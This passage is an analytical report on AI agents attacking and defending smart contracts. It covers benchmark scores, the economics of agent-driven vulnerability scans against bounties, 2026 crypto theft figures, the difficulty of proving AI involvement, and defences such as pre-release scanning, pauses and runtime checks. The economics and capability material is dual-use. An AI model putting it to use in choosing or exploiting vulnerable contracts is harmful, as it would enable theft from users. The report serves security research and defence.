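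Agents did better at attacking contracts than at finding or repairing flaws. OpenAI suggests this is because an attack has an explicit goal, so the agent can keep trying until the money is gone. An agent asked to list all the flaws in a project sometimes stopped after the first one, since it had no indication that more remained.

When Peng and colleagues reran the attacks in early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41.4% and 49.7%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed, compared with 71.0% in OpenAI's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest in the rerun, at 61.1%, and fully solved 9 of the 16 tasks. There were three tasks that no agent fully solved, and all three required several interactions with a protocol.

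The test has only 24 flaws, too few to reliably separate agents with similar scores. Each flaw is worth about four percentage points, and most agents had only one run. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% with little reasoning, 16.7% with a medium amount and 29.2% with the maximum. Peng and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may lead a model to overthink simple attacks, but luck is at least as plausible an explanation for such an erratic pattern.

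One model, Claude Opus 4.6, took part in three of the tests, with these results:

| Test | What the agent faced | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, rerun by Peng and colleagues | Older audit findings on a clean local chain | 58.3% of points |
| *CyberChainBench* | Real thefts, with the type and location of the flaw supplied | 37.4% of the thieves' profit |
| Recent incidents, chosen by Peng and colleagues | 22 new thefts, without hints or ready tokens | 0 of 22 solved |

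The same model's results fell from more than half of the available points to zero as the cases became newer and the agent had to do more of the work itself, although the units differ. Several conditions changed at once, so the table can't show whether memory, hints or the missing tokens mattered most.

The recent incidents varied in difficulty. When agents only had to find the flaw, nearly all of them found it in six of the 22 incidents, and most of those six involved a clear error in a single function. In four others, including a theft that used a flash loan, none of the eight agents that Peng and colleagues tried found the flaw. When asked to exploit the flaws, agents typically spent most of their six hours reading code and querying the chain without settling on a plan.

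## Whether the results hold for unknown flaws and real thefts

Tests on known flaws leave out the cost of searches that find nothing. In October 2025 Xiao and colleagues measured that cost by having two agents, one running GPT-5 and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5, examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws.

### A search that barely paid for itself

The contracts were on BNB Chain, with public source code and at least a little money at stake. Both agents examined each contract once, on a forked chain, and found the same two flaws. Xiao and colleagues calculated the costs for GPT-5, which was cheaper to run.

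| | Total | Per contract examined | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1.30 | $1,847 |
| Cost of running GPT-5 | $3,476 | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Difference | $218 | $0.08 | $109 |

The search brought in 6% more than it cost. Sonnet 4.5 took the same amount, so it would have lost money if its search cost over 6% more than this one.

Finding two flaws is not enough to show that such searches are profitable. If searches of this size find two flaws on average, about four in ten would find one or none by chance. A search that finds one flaw of average value loses $1,629.

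The value of a flaw also changes over time. One of the two was worth about $2,500 in October but would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. The June amount alone would have covered the cost of the whole search five times over, but the October amount was less than that cost.

The bill covers only the use of the model. Someone also had to build the harness, run it and check the results. At $50 an hour, the $218 left over would pay for just over four hours of that work. But an attacker could spread the cost of the harness over many searches or use one that someone else has published. Xiao and colleagues announced that they would release theirs. Gas would probably have cost a few cents or dollars. Competition matters far more, because an attacker who lost 6% of the revenue to rivals would have made no profit.

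Xiao and colleagues regard their costs as a rough upper bound, because they chose the contracts with simple filters and an attacker could skip more of the unpromising ones. Skipping half the contracts without missing either flaw would have raised the profit from $218 to almost $2,000.

That would still be a small income from a large market. The agents examined every contract that met the criteria among the 9.4 million deployed on BNB Chain in six months. An operator couldn't have earned ten times as much by spending ten times as much, because there were no more such contracts to search. The operator would have had to search other chains, older contracts, contracts without public source code, or contracts holding even less money.

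The agents found a flaw in 0.07% of the contracts, which is below the lowest incidence rate that Gervais and Zhou considered. The true rate may be higher, since the agents could have missed some flaws.

### What happened to the two contracts

One flaw let users credit themselves with extra tokens, and the other let anyone collect fees meant for someone else. Both resemble the access control errors that an attacker can exploit with little or no capital.

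Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers of the first contract, so they began planning a rescue with SEAL, a group that helps protect crypto funds at risk. Before they could carry it out, an anonymous hacker acting to protect the owners (a "white hat") withdrew the money and returned it to them.

Nobody rescued the money in the second contract, and four days after the agent found the flaw, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000.

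These events confirm that the flaws were real and that the simulation's estimate of what could be stolen was about right for at least the second one. They also suggest that an attacker would have had little time to act. A thief who ran the same search but waited five days would have missed the second flaw and lost almost $1,000, because the $2,500 from the first would not have covered the cost of the search. Nobody has established whether the white hat and the thief used AI. If they did not, people were already competing without it for flaws worth a few thousand dollars.

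### Later searches

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models solve many more test cases, so a similar search today would probably find flaws that GPT-5 missed. But nobody seems to have published the costs of a later search of this kind, and without them we can't tell from the flaws found whether searching is profitable.

zkSecurity, which audits cryptographic software, reports that its AI-assisted search found real vulnerabilities in Cloudflare's CIRCL library and many other projects that would have taken a long time to audit. How productive the search was also depends on how many projects the company examined without success.

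zkSecurity also describes the first two known attacks on live systems that use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. In both systems, the developers had not finished a setup step correctly. Audits usually leave this step out, but according to zkSecurity a very simple prompt is enough to detect the error. In one case white hats used the flaw to rescue about $1.5 million, while in the other an attacker took 5 ether. The same mistake was worth a fortune in one system and very little in the other, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that revenue depends mainly on how much a contract holds.

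A search among mostly sound contracts also needs a low rate of false alarms, which tests on known flaws seldom measure. Peng and colleagues note that neither EVMbench nor their own evaluation counted false alarms. If an agent wrongly flagged 1% of sound contracts, a search of 2,849 contracts would produce about 28 false alarms alongside the two real flaws, and a person would have to check them all. Xiao and colleagues avoided most of this work by running the attack programs on a forked chain.

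### Rivals, pauses and rescues on a live chain

On a forked chain, nobody else is trying to take the money. On a live chain, a transaction usually waits briefly in a public queue before the network adds it to a block. Automated traders watch this queue and run the waiting transactions on their own copies of the chain. If a transaction makes a profit, they can submit a version that sends the profit to themselves and offer a higher fee to go first. The original attack then fails because the contract is already empty. Even without a public queue, whoever assembles the block can see its transactions, and in the Makina theft most of the money went to a block builder.

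Rivals therefore threaten small thefts more than large ones, at least in proportion. Someone who finds a flaw worth $10 million can lose half to a rival and still become rich, but losing half the takings from the two flaws GPT-5 found would have turned its profit into a loss.

The people who run a system can also pause it. After an attacker took about $2.23 million from Hydration, a DeFi blockchain that depends on the Polkadot network, its operators paused the whole network. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that they also offered the attacker 10% as a "bounty" for returning the money. A pause protects only the money the attacker has not yet taken, and an operator has to notice the attack first. Xiao and colleagues could not reach a developer for either of the two contracts that GPT-5 found, so an emergency pause seems unlikely in such cases.

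Some hackers take the money first and negotiate afterwards. In September 2026 a group withdrew about 4,000 of the 4,200 bitcoins held on Liquid Network, a system built on top of Bitcoin. Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026) explains that an error in the network's software let them create unbacked tokens and exchange them for bitcoins worth $320 million.

The group called themselves white hats and told the developer, Blockstream, to fix the error before they would return anything. Blockstream paused deposits and withdrawals, fixed the error and recovered about 85% of the money. *‘White hat’ hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026) describes the remaining $47 million as a reward that the hackers kept. Chainalysis reported a day later that Liquid was still discussing the return of that $47 million. A test harness would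 have credited an agent with the full $320 million, but a real thief may prefer to keep 15% and avoid being pursued by the police and the whole industry.

Companies that issue dollar-pegged tokens can also freeze stolen ones. Thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026, in the biggest crypto theft so far. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) dates the first transfers to around 4:20 p.m. Eastern time and the first freezes to 5:14 p.m. In between, the thieves exchanged $325 million in dollar tokens for ether worth $285 million, losing 12% of the value to get a currency that nobody could freeze. CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) implies that about $2.9 billion of the money stolen that month was later frozen or returned, most of it presumably from the Binance theft.

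Most thieves would not face such a fast response. Blockaid had found no freezes in the earlier USDC thefts it reviewed, and an issuer's staff would be unlikely to act within an hour on a theft of a few thousand dollars.

### Contracts without public source code

Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, reported in June 2026 that attackers had stolen at least $36.7 million in six months from protocols with unverified contracts. The developers of such contracts have never published matching source code, so outsiders see only the bytecode, the code that the blockchain runs. Bytecode is hard for people to read, which used to give these contracts some protection.

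There were four thefts, from Truebit, Trusted Volumes, Aperture Finance and Ekubo. The largest, from Truebit in January, was $26 million, about 70% of the total. The total is less than 3% of what CertiK counted as stolen from crypto in the first half of 2026.

BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that Chainalysis ties the surge to AI-assisted attacks. Chainalysis argues that language models can analyse bytecode much faster than any human team once a program has translated it into something closer to source code. Attackers could then scan thousands of contracts and rank them by likely yield. Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) reports a warning from Sully Hanif of Chainalysis that attackers are already using language models this way.

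This is evidence that AI could have helped, but it doesn't show that any of the four thieves used a model. BeInCrypto also cites Anthropic's research on what agents can steal in simulation. In the 2025 experiments, however, Xiao and colleagues gave the agents source code and excluded contracts without it from their search, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well agents read bytecode.

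The Truebit theft is the case with the most detail. Chainalysis found that the attacker had probably practised the technique on smaller targets first, according to NewsBTC's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts*. An agent working through a long list of contracts might leave the same pattern of attacks, but so might a careful human thief. DL News' *Crypto hack with AI stand to make millions of dollars* calls the theft a likely candidate for AI assistance, though not a confirmed one.

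Truebit was also one of the difficult cases in the updated SCONE-bench, and weaker Claude models failed on it. The theft took place in January, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If those weaker models are a fair guide to what the thief could have used then, an agent probably didn't carry out the attack without expert help, though it could have helped an expert read the code.

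### How much thieves took in 2026

Published totals for 2026 differ because security firms count different things. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) covers crypto security incidents in general, while other firms count only attacks on projects, or only attacks on DeFi. Unchained's *Crypto lost $1.1 billion across 212 exploits in H1 2026* (2026) reports Blockaid's figures, and The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) compares them with two other firms' figures.

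| Firm | What it counted, January to June 2026 | Losses | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | Security incidents | $1.31 billion | 344 |
| Blockaid | Exploits it had verified | about $1.1 billion | 212 |
| Immunefi | Hacks of crypto projects | about $972 million | 207 |
| QuillAudits | DeFi hacks | $935 million | 87 |

The firms' loss totals differ by about 40% from lowest to highest, but their incident counts differ fourfold. The same few large thefts appear in every firm's data and account for most of the losses, while the incident counts depend on how many small incidents each firm includes.

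CertiK's dashboard extends the figures to 21 November. Its monthly losses for 2026, after subtracting frozen and returned money, add up to about $6.1 billion over 808 incidents. October accounts for $3.7 billion of this, mostly because of Binance, and the other months for about $2.4 billion.

In November the total returned to its usual level. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that CertiK counted $268.2 million for the month, of which thieves took $207.6 million, or 77%, by breaking into 11 wallets. PeckShield, another security firm, reached almost the same total, and CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that about half of it came from a single victim, the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa.

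### Stolen access and flawed code

Researchers test agents on flaws in smart contracts, but most of the money stolen in 2026 was taken in other ways. In the second quarter, thieves took $674.9 million through failures of access control and operations and $87.7 million through flaws in smart contracts, according to Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026). Access control here covers the keys, people and computers behind a protocol as well as its code.

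Two attacks in April caused 75.5% of that quarter's losses. One took $285 million from Drift Protocol on 1 April, according to The Block's *Crypto hack theft falls 7% in June to $76 million* (2026). The other hit the bridge of KelpDAO, a DeFi project. Hacken links both to North Korea, traces them to compromised people and infrastructure, and writes that an ordinary code audit would have caught neither. According to Blockaid, two of the four largest thefts of the half-year began with attackers approaching staff on LinkedIn and ended with the attackers controlling people who approve a project's transactions.

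The Binance hack followed a similar pattern. *The $6.3 billion Binance hack* (Roberts, 2026) reports the company's statement that the likely cause was a developer's compromised laptop. *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the intruders could then approve withdrawals. The tracing companies Chainalysis and TRM Labs both blame the North Korean group TraderTraitor. Binance is a company that holds its customers' money, so this wasn't a theft from DeFi.

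The published categories can hide this distinction. CertiK's dashboard lists $6.41 billion, or 97% of October's losses, under "Exploit". That sum must include the Binance theft, which leaves between $10 million and $110 million for the month's other 48 exploits, depending on which estimate of the theft CertiK used. Anyone who took "Exploit" to mean flawed smart contracts would greatly overestimate their share of the losses. CertiK's categories also don't separate attacks that used flash loans, so they can't be used to extend Hall and Stieger's count beyond 2024.

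Other firms disagree about the same thefts. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) attributes $713 million to vulnerable contracts in the first half of the year. If Hacken's figure of $87.7 million for the second quarter is right, about $625 million of that was lost in the first quarter, but CertiK put first-quarter losses from all causes at only about $600 million. Beosin and Hacken must therefore be counting or classifying some thefts differently.

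A single large theft can reverse the trend in these figures. The losses Hacken recorded from contract flaws fell by two thirds between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, a year in which agents became much better at exploiting such flaws. But the earlier quarter included the $223 million theft from Cetus. If Hacken counted that theft in full, losses from all other contract flaws were about $40 million in that quarter and more than doubled over the year. The overall fall is therefore not strong evidence against a wave of AI thefts.

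AI may also have helped with some of the large thefts in a way that doesn't involve finding flaws in code. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken told Cointelegraph that it helps attackers pick out vulnerable employees and write convincing messages to them.

This difference is easy to lose in a summary. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, lists Drift and KelpDAO among breaches that AI enabled through fake videos, deception and automated scanning for flaws. An AI system wrote the summary, and the page carries a notice that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view. These two thefts don't show that agents now rob DeFi protocols, because both began elsewhere.

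### Why AI use is hard to prove

A blockchain records which address sent a transaction, which contracts it called and where the money went, but not how the sender found the flaw. That work takes place on the sender's own computers or on a forked chain. An expert and an agent can produce the same transaction, and the attack program reaches the blockchain as bytecode, without the comments and most of the names that might reveal its author's style.

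Investigators therefore look for indirect signs. Natalie Newson, an investigator at CertiK, told Cointelegraph that she watches for changes in attackers' behaviour. In the first half of 2026, CertiK recorded 73 attacks on code that had been on a blockchain for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025, so the annual rate more than tripled. Newson takes this as a sign that AI lets attackers examine far more code than before.

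Her explanation is plausible, because old contracts are numerous and tedious to read, and tedium doesn't slow an agent. But there are other possible explanations. The number of contracts more than a year old grows every year, though by much less than threefold. A single newly discovered error can also expose many old contracts that share the same code, and an ordinary program can find the copies. Even if AI is the reason, the thieves could be experts who now work faster rather than newcomers.

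As a second sign, Ajayi told DL News that Hacken had seen attackers try identical attacks on many contracts at once and probe thousands of contracts within minutes. He called this consistent with "scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance", and he was right to leave both possibilities open. Attackers have long used scripts, and identical attempts fit a fixed script at least as well as an LLM agent, whose behaviour varies from one run to the next.

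Better evidence would have to come from outside the blockchain, such as a thief's computer, a confession, or a model company's records of a customer's requests. Even then, "AI-assisted" could mean that an expert had a chatbot tidy up some code, or that a beginner typed one request and received a finished attack. Only the second would show that agents had replaced expertise. Investigators would need to know who the thief was and how much that person could do without AI to tell the two cases apart.

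### What a rise in small thefts would show

If agents make it cheaper to search for flaws, thieves will probably attack contracts that were once too small to be worth the effort. The 2026 figures could be an early sign of this. Blockaid called the first half of the year the worst on record by number of incidents, with 3.4 times as many as in all of 2025. Immunefi also counted more incidents than in any earlier half-year.

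CertiK's dashboard, by contrast, shows 409 incidents in the first half of 2026, slightly fewer than the 427 a year earlier. (CertiK's half-year report gave 344, evidently from a narrower or earlier count.) The dashboard includes phishing and other scams, and a fall in those could hide a rise in attacks on code. But Blockaid's figures imply that it recorded only about 62 incidents in all of 2025, when CertiK recorded 799. Much of Blockaid's increase may therefore come from verifying a larger share of thefts.

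CertiK's incident count did rise later in the year, from 223 in the second quarter to 255 in the third. September and October had 96 each, the most in any month since January 2025, which had 104.

Outside the four largest thefts in Blockaid's count, more than 200 attacks took about $358 million according to Unchained, although its own total implies closer to $400 million. Both figures put the average well over $1.5 million, hundreds of times what GPT-5 took per flaw. But a few dozen medium-sized thefts could produce such an average even if most of the others were tiny, so the typical size matters more than the average.

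Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, argued in the summer of 2026 that fears of a "hackpocalypse" were a false alarm, noting that the yearly median theft and monthly losses had both fallen. The smaller median supports his view if the question is how much damage attackers do, but it is also what one would expect if agents were making small targets worthwhile. Monthly losses have since risen, even excluding Binance.

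A lower median in dollars may also reflect lower cryptocurrency prices. The 1,299 ether that Makina lost in January were worth about $4.13 million at the time, but would be worth $2.2 million at the price CoinLab listed around the start of December. An identical theft eleven months later would therefore look about half as large in dollars, even if thieves had not turned to smaller targets.

Better defences at large protocols could also push thieves who don't use AI towards smaller protocols. A rise in small thefts would therefore show that small targets had become relatively more attractive, but not why. AI would be a more likely explanation if the rise followed the release of stronger models and was concentrated in flaws that those models can exploit in tests. Measuring thefts in ether or another fixed unit, using counts from a firm that hadn't changed its methods, would also rule out some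 other explanations.

Even if thefts didn't rise, that wouldn't rule out the use of AI in thefts, because developers can use agents to fix flaws and firms overlook the smallest thefts. In October 2025, a thief took about $1,000 in fees from a contract that researchers happened to be watching. Otherwise, probably only the owners of the money would have noticed.

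## Whether cheap search favours attackers or defenders

Developers can run the same agents as thieves, and can do so before anyone deposits money. If enough of them find and fix flaws this way, cheaper search could reduce losses. Xiao and colleagues designed SCONE-bench so that developers can also run its agent on their own unreleased contracts. Gervais and Zhou expect attackers to gain more, because a thief earns more from a flaw than an honest finder does.

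### The case for defenders

Before release, a contract holds no money and its developer can still change every line. The developer also knows what each function should do, which an outsider has to guess. If the developer fixes a flaw at this stage, no later attacker can exploit it.

The developer's agent only has to find the flaws that attackers' agents would find, and agents often find the same ones. In the search of 2,849 contracts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same two flaws. The two runs of o3-pro on Gervais and Zhou's 36 historical cases also found mostly the same flaws. If a developer had made one run and an attacker the other, the developer would have found between 76% and 89% of the flaws the attacker found. A developer could find more of them by running the agent several times, for a few dollars more.

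But attackers can also try repeatedly, and can do so for years. A contract that passes the developer's check in 2026 will still be on the blockchain when stronger models come out. The developer's early advantage therefore lasts only if someone keeps checking the contract and can still act on any flaws they find.

### The break-even model

Gervais and Zhou describe a race between attackers and bounty hunters who use the same tool. A scan costs c, a share r of contracts has an exploitable flaw (the incidence rate), and each flaw is worth V to a thief. A bounty hunter receives a share b of V. Since both sides have the same tool, each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. Their average profits per scan are:

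attacker: rV/2 − c

bounty hunter: brV/2 − c

Scanning breaks even at a value of V = 2c/r for the attacker and V = 2c/(br) for the bounty hunter. With a scan cost c of $3, an incidence rate r of 0.1% and a bounty b of 10%, the break-even values are $6,000 and $60,000. Finding one flaw takes an average of 1,000 scans, which cost $3,000. A rival finds it first half the time, so each payout has to cover $6,000 of scanning.

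Attackers and bounty hunters can both spend their earnings on more scans. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that attackers will end up scanning far more than bounty hunters unless bounties approach the full value of the flaw or defenders' costs fall tenfold.

The tenfold gap comes entirely from the 10% bounty. Cheaper scans lower both thresholds, and rarer flaws or more rivals raise both, but the ratio stays at ten. The model shows that theft pays better than a small bounty, which was equally true when people did the searching, so it isn't evidence that better agents shift the balance towards attackers.

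The two thresholds are also somewhat low. o3-pro cost an average of $3.59 per run in Gervais and Zhou's results, more than the $3 they describe as a high estimate. It succeeded in 54% of runs, whereas they assume that a scan always finds the flaw if there is one. Correcting both assumptions raises the thresholds to about $13,000 and $132,000.

### Developers who scan their own code

In the model, defenders are outsiders looking for a reward. A developer who scans a contract before release, by contrast, protects the whole of V and doesn't have to race anyone to find the flaw. If an attacker would otherwise have found it, the scan is worthwhile once V exceeds c/r, which is $3,000 with the original figures.

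| Who scans | Value of finding a flaw | Chance of being first | Break-even value of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | V | 100% | $3,000 |
| Attacker | V | 50% | $6,000 |
| Bounty hunter | 10% of V | 50% | $60,000 |

If attackers would have exploited only half of the flaws, the developer's threshold rises to $6,000, the same as the attacker's. But new code probably contains more flaws than code that has survived for a while on a blockchain, which lowers the developer's threshold. A developer also has few contracts to check, and scanning one of them a hundred times would cost $300, which is trivial for a protocol that expects to hold millions.

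The argument is weaker for small contracts, because V usually belongs to the users. A developer who issues a token and leaves may lose nothing when a thief empties the contract. Even a conscientious developer has to set up the agent, read its report and fix the code, which takes time worth far more than $3. The contracts most at risk are therefore those that hold too little to interest a bounty hunter and whose developers have left or don't care.

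The company or foundation behind a blockchain could scan these contracts on everyone's behalf, since the model fees are small, but it would then need someone to act on what it found.

### The model applied to a real search

Scanning 2,849 contracts at $1.22 each cost $3,476 and found two flaws, an incidence rate of 0.07%. If a rival had reached one of the flaws first, the other would have had to be worth $3,476 for the attacker to break even. The average find was worth only $1,847, so the attacker would have lost money.

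A thief who loses half the races would need a scan to cost less than 65 cents to break even. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens per successful exploit fell by about 22% every two months. If the cost of a scan fell as fast, it would reach 65 cents in about five months. However, they measured the fall on successful runs, which account for little of the cost of a search.

A bounty hunter would have earned much less than an attacker. A bounty of a tenth of the combined value of both flaws would have been $369, about a ninth of the cost of the search, and probably nobody would have paid it, since there was no developer to contact.

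The calculation isn't much better for the developers as a group. If each had paid for one scan, they would have spent $3,476 to protect $3,694. But one of the flaws had been worth far more a few months earlier, and a developer can't know before release how much a contract will hold.

### Repairing a contract that is already live

Developers can replace the code of a live contract only if they planned for it. The usual method is a proxy, a contract at a fixed address that forwards each call to a second contract, which the owner can replace. Only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts in *CyberChainBench*, or 28%, used one. For the rest, defenders could at most pause the contract, rescue the money or urge users to withdraw it. Thieves can also learn where to look from a public warning. However, anyone who steals the key of a proxy's owner can install code that hands over the funds.

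*CyberChainBench* tested repairs on 94 of the contracts with proxies. Agents received the type and location of the flaw and a record of the real attack, and had 30 minutes to write a patch. A patch passed if it reduced the attacker's profit to less than 1% of the original and past transactions by ordinary users still worked.

The benchmark reports its best score inconsistently. The abstract gives 23.4%, for GPT-5.5, while the main results table gives 24.5% for GPT-5.2 and another table gives the same model 17.5%. The text names Claude Opus 4.7 as the leader with 21.3%. GPT-5.2's score is probably 24.5%, which is 23 of the 94 cases, because 17.5% doesn't match any whole number of cases. Whichever figure is right, the best agent failed to repair more than three quarters of the contracts.

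Blocking the attack was easier than also preserving ordinary use. GPT-5.5's patches blocked 47.9% of attacks, but about half of those patches also broke ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro's blocked 98.9%, almost always by breaking the contract for everyone, and only 1.1% of its patches passed. A patch that breaks the contract could still be useful in an emergency, since it has the same effect as a pause.

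An earlier result from EVMbench is very different. Peng and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of flaws in that benchmark when told which mechanism was broken. The agents in *CyberChainBench* also knew what was wrong, so having this information can't explain the gap. The gap is probably due to how each benchmark tests repairs. EVMbench uses the project's own tests, while *CyberChainBench* replays real transactions on a live contract. A correct fix to a faulty fee formula, for instance, might make some of those past transactions fail.

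In ordinary software, too, repairing a known flaw seems easier than finding one. *BountyBench* (2025) valued each task at the bounty a company had paid for the same flaw. Agents completed $14,793.50 worth of repairs but only $5,825 worth of detection, counting each bounty once. Both comparisons suggest that developers should use agents early, while they can still edit the code freely and run their own tests.

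### How much time a defender has

Gervais and Zhou estimated how often their agent, A1, would have finished analysing an already live contract before the thief struck. They measured the time from when the flaw appeared on the blockchain to the theft in 19 historical attacks. They then repeatedly paired one of these intervals at random with one of A1's running times, and varied the delay before A1 started.

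According to their abstract, the chance of success is 86–89% if A1 starts immediately and 6–21% if it starts a week late. These two ranges measure different things. The first covers only whether A1 finishes in time, while the second also requires it to find the flaw. Separating the two for o3-pro gives a milder decline:

| Delay before the scan | Chance of finishing before the theft | Chance of also finding the flaw |
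|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 45% |
| 6 hours | 70% | 38% |
| 1 day | 50% | 27% |
| 3 days | 44% | 24% |
| 1 week | 39% | 21% |

A week's delay therefore cuts the chance by a little more than half, and most of the decline comes on the first day. Gervais and Zhou also write that half of the flaws stayed open for more than 24 days. At least half would then still have been open after a week, so their results fit 24 hours much better.

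How much a late start reduces profit also depends on how rare flaws are. Gervais and Zhou state in one place that o3-pro stays profitable with a 30-day delay at an incidence rate of 0.1%, but in another that this requires 0.6%. They count at most $20,000 per flaw. With a 21% chance of success after a week, a scan at the lower rate brings in at most $4.20 but costs at least $6 with their allowance for overheads, so the higher rate must be the correct one.

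These estimates are probably optimistic for defenders, because the thefts date from 2021 to 2025, when most attackers had no capable agents. Gervais and Zhou accept that past data would no longer apply if attackers also had A1. Even a finished analysis protects the money only if someone can then pause the contract or move the funds.

### AI auditing

Peng and colleagues tested 26 combinations of models, scaffolds and settings on 120 flaws from audit contests. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found 47.5% of them, and the next best found 37.5%. If a developer's agent has an independent 47.5% chance of finding each flaw, it will find all the flaws in a three-flaw contract only 11% of the time, while an attacker needs just one that the developer missed.

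An agent's mistakes can also mislead developers. None of the 26 combinations found either of the two flaws in a project called Sequence, and Opus 4.6 listed the faulty part as secure. Every agent also missed a rounding error in another project, the same kind of flaw that cost Balancer over $100 million. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents first to screen for common errors, then having human auditors check the results and look for flaws specific to the protocol.

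These tests date from February and March 2026. Models have since become much better at attacking contracts, and probably at auditing them, but a high score on attacks doesn't show how many flaws an agent would miss in an audit.

Agents can also save auditors time after a flaw has been found. *PoCo* (Andersson, Bobadilla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns an auditor's written description of a flaw into a program that demonstrates it. In tests with three models on 23 real flaws, the agent produced 50 programs that ran, and 32 of them were correct when checked against the developers' fixes. The other 18 did not demonstrate the flaw properly, so an auditor still has to examine every program.

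### Larger bounties

Raising the bounty from 10% to 50% of V would lower the bounty hunter's threshold from $60,000 to $12,000. A bounty can compete with theft even if it is less than the full value of the flaw, because attackers have to launder the money and may go to prison. If this makes a stolen dollar worth only 50 cents to the attacker, the attacker's threshold doubles to $12,000, the same as the bounty hunter's threshold with a 50% bounty.

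It is uncertain whether larger bounties would attract more people. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) builds on an earlier model in which higher rewards help honest researchers find a flaw before attackers do. But it also cites data from more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne, a bounty platform, where researchers responded only weakly to higher rewards and seemed to care more about other things. Those data predate AI agents. Someone who runs agents on thousands of contracts pays for every scan, so they may care more about the reward.

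AI has also made bounty programmes harder to run. Bugcrowd, another platform, reported that its submission queue had grown 334% in three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports.

Platforms that serve DeFi have responded by restricting who can submit reports and how often. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until it has paid them for one, and Cantina requires a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam. Oyama and colleagues point out that such rules burden honest researchers but not attackers, who never use the platforms.

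In the worked example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the company's total costs rise by 9%, because attackers find more of the flaws first. If processing is expensive enough, the company saves money overall. The numbers are illustrative, but the loss from stricter rules is largest for companies with the most to lose from an attack, which in DeFi would include the largest protocols.

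Both this model and Gervais and Zhou's assume that the two sides race for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite research by RAND, an American research institute, on how often different people discover the same flaw. The rate was under 1% within 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. When such overlap is low, a bounty hunter rarely loses a race, but also rarely finds the flaw that a thief would have used. Agents may make overlap more common, since even models from different companies, such as GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, can find the same flaws. Bounties would then prevent more thefts than they did when only people were searching.

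### Pauses and automatic checks

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 601 attacks between 2016 and 2026 in which an emergency measure, such as a pause or a freeze, could have helped. Defenders used such a measure in 130 of them (22%). Those 130 attacks accounted for $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion lost, so defenders used emergency measures much more often in large thefts.

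Elem and Talmon could verify the timing of 52 interventions. Small groups that held the keys to pause a protocol typically took about 30 minutes to contain an attack, appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. Elem and Talmon recommend the fastest measures for protocols exposed to flash-loan attacks, but even 30 minutes is too slow to stop a theft in a single transaction. When a thief robbed the protocol Cork in May 2025, its team paused the remaining markets within about an hour, but the market under attack was already empty.

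The Balancer theft of November 2025 shows that pausing trading after an attack has begun can still save money. The developers had let the power to pause some older pools expire so that those pools would become unchangeable, and the attacker drained them. The team could still pause newer pools with the same flaw, and did so after a monitoring company detected the attack.

A pause is more useful if a defender finds the flaw before any thief does. In A1's estimates, 84% of scans started an hour after a flaw appeared would have finished before the theft, and 30 minutes is short compared with the days that many flaws lay open. Agents and pauses therefore work well together, but only for protocols that have someone available to trigger the pause. Users also have to trust that person, who could block withdrawals for other reasons or have the key stolen.

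Other defences need neither a person nor advance knowledge of the flaw. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input. A related method checks the rule each time the program runs. In January 2026 Linea, a network built on Ethereum, added the Credible Layer, which does this, to the software that orders its transactions. Developers specify outcomes that should never occur, such as a single transaction making a healthy loan eligible for liquidation. The network simulates each transaction first and drops any that would cause one.

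This system could stop a flash-loan attack that happens too fast for a human to pause. According to Elem and Talmon, the early adopters, including the lending protocol Euler, have each written between one and six rules. They say the system produces no false alarms, but a badly written rule could still block legitimate transactions. Like a formal proof, the system doesn't protect against outcomes the developers didn't think to forbid.
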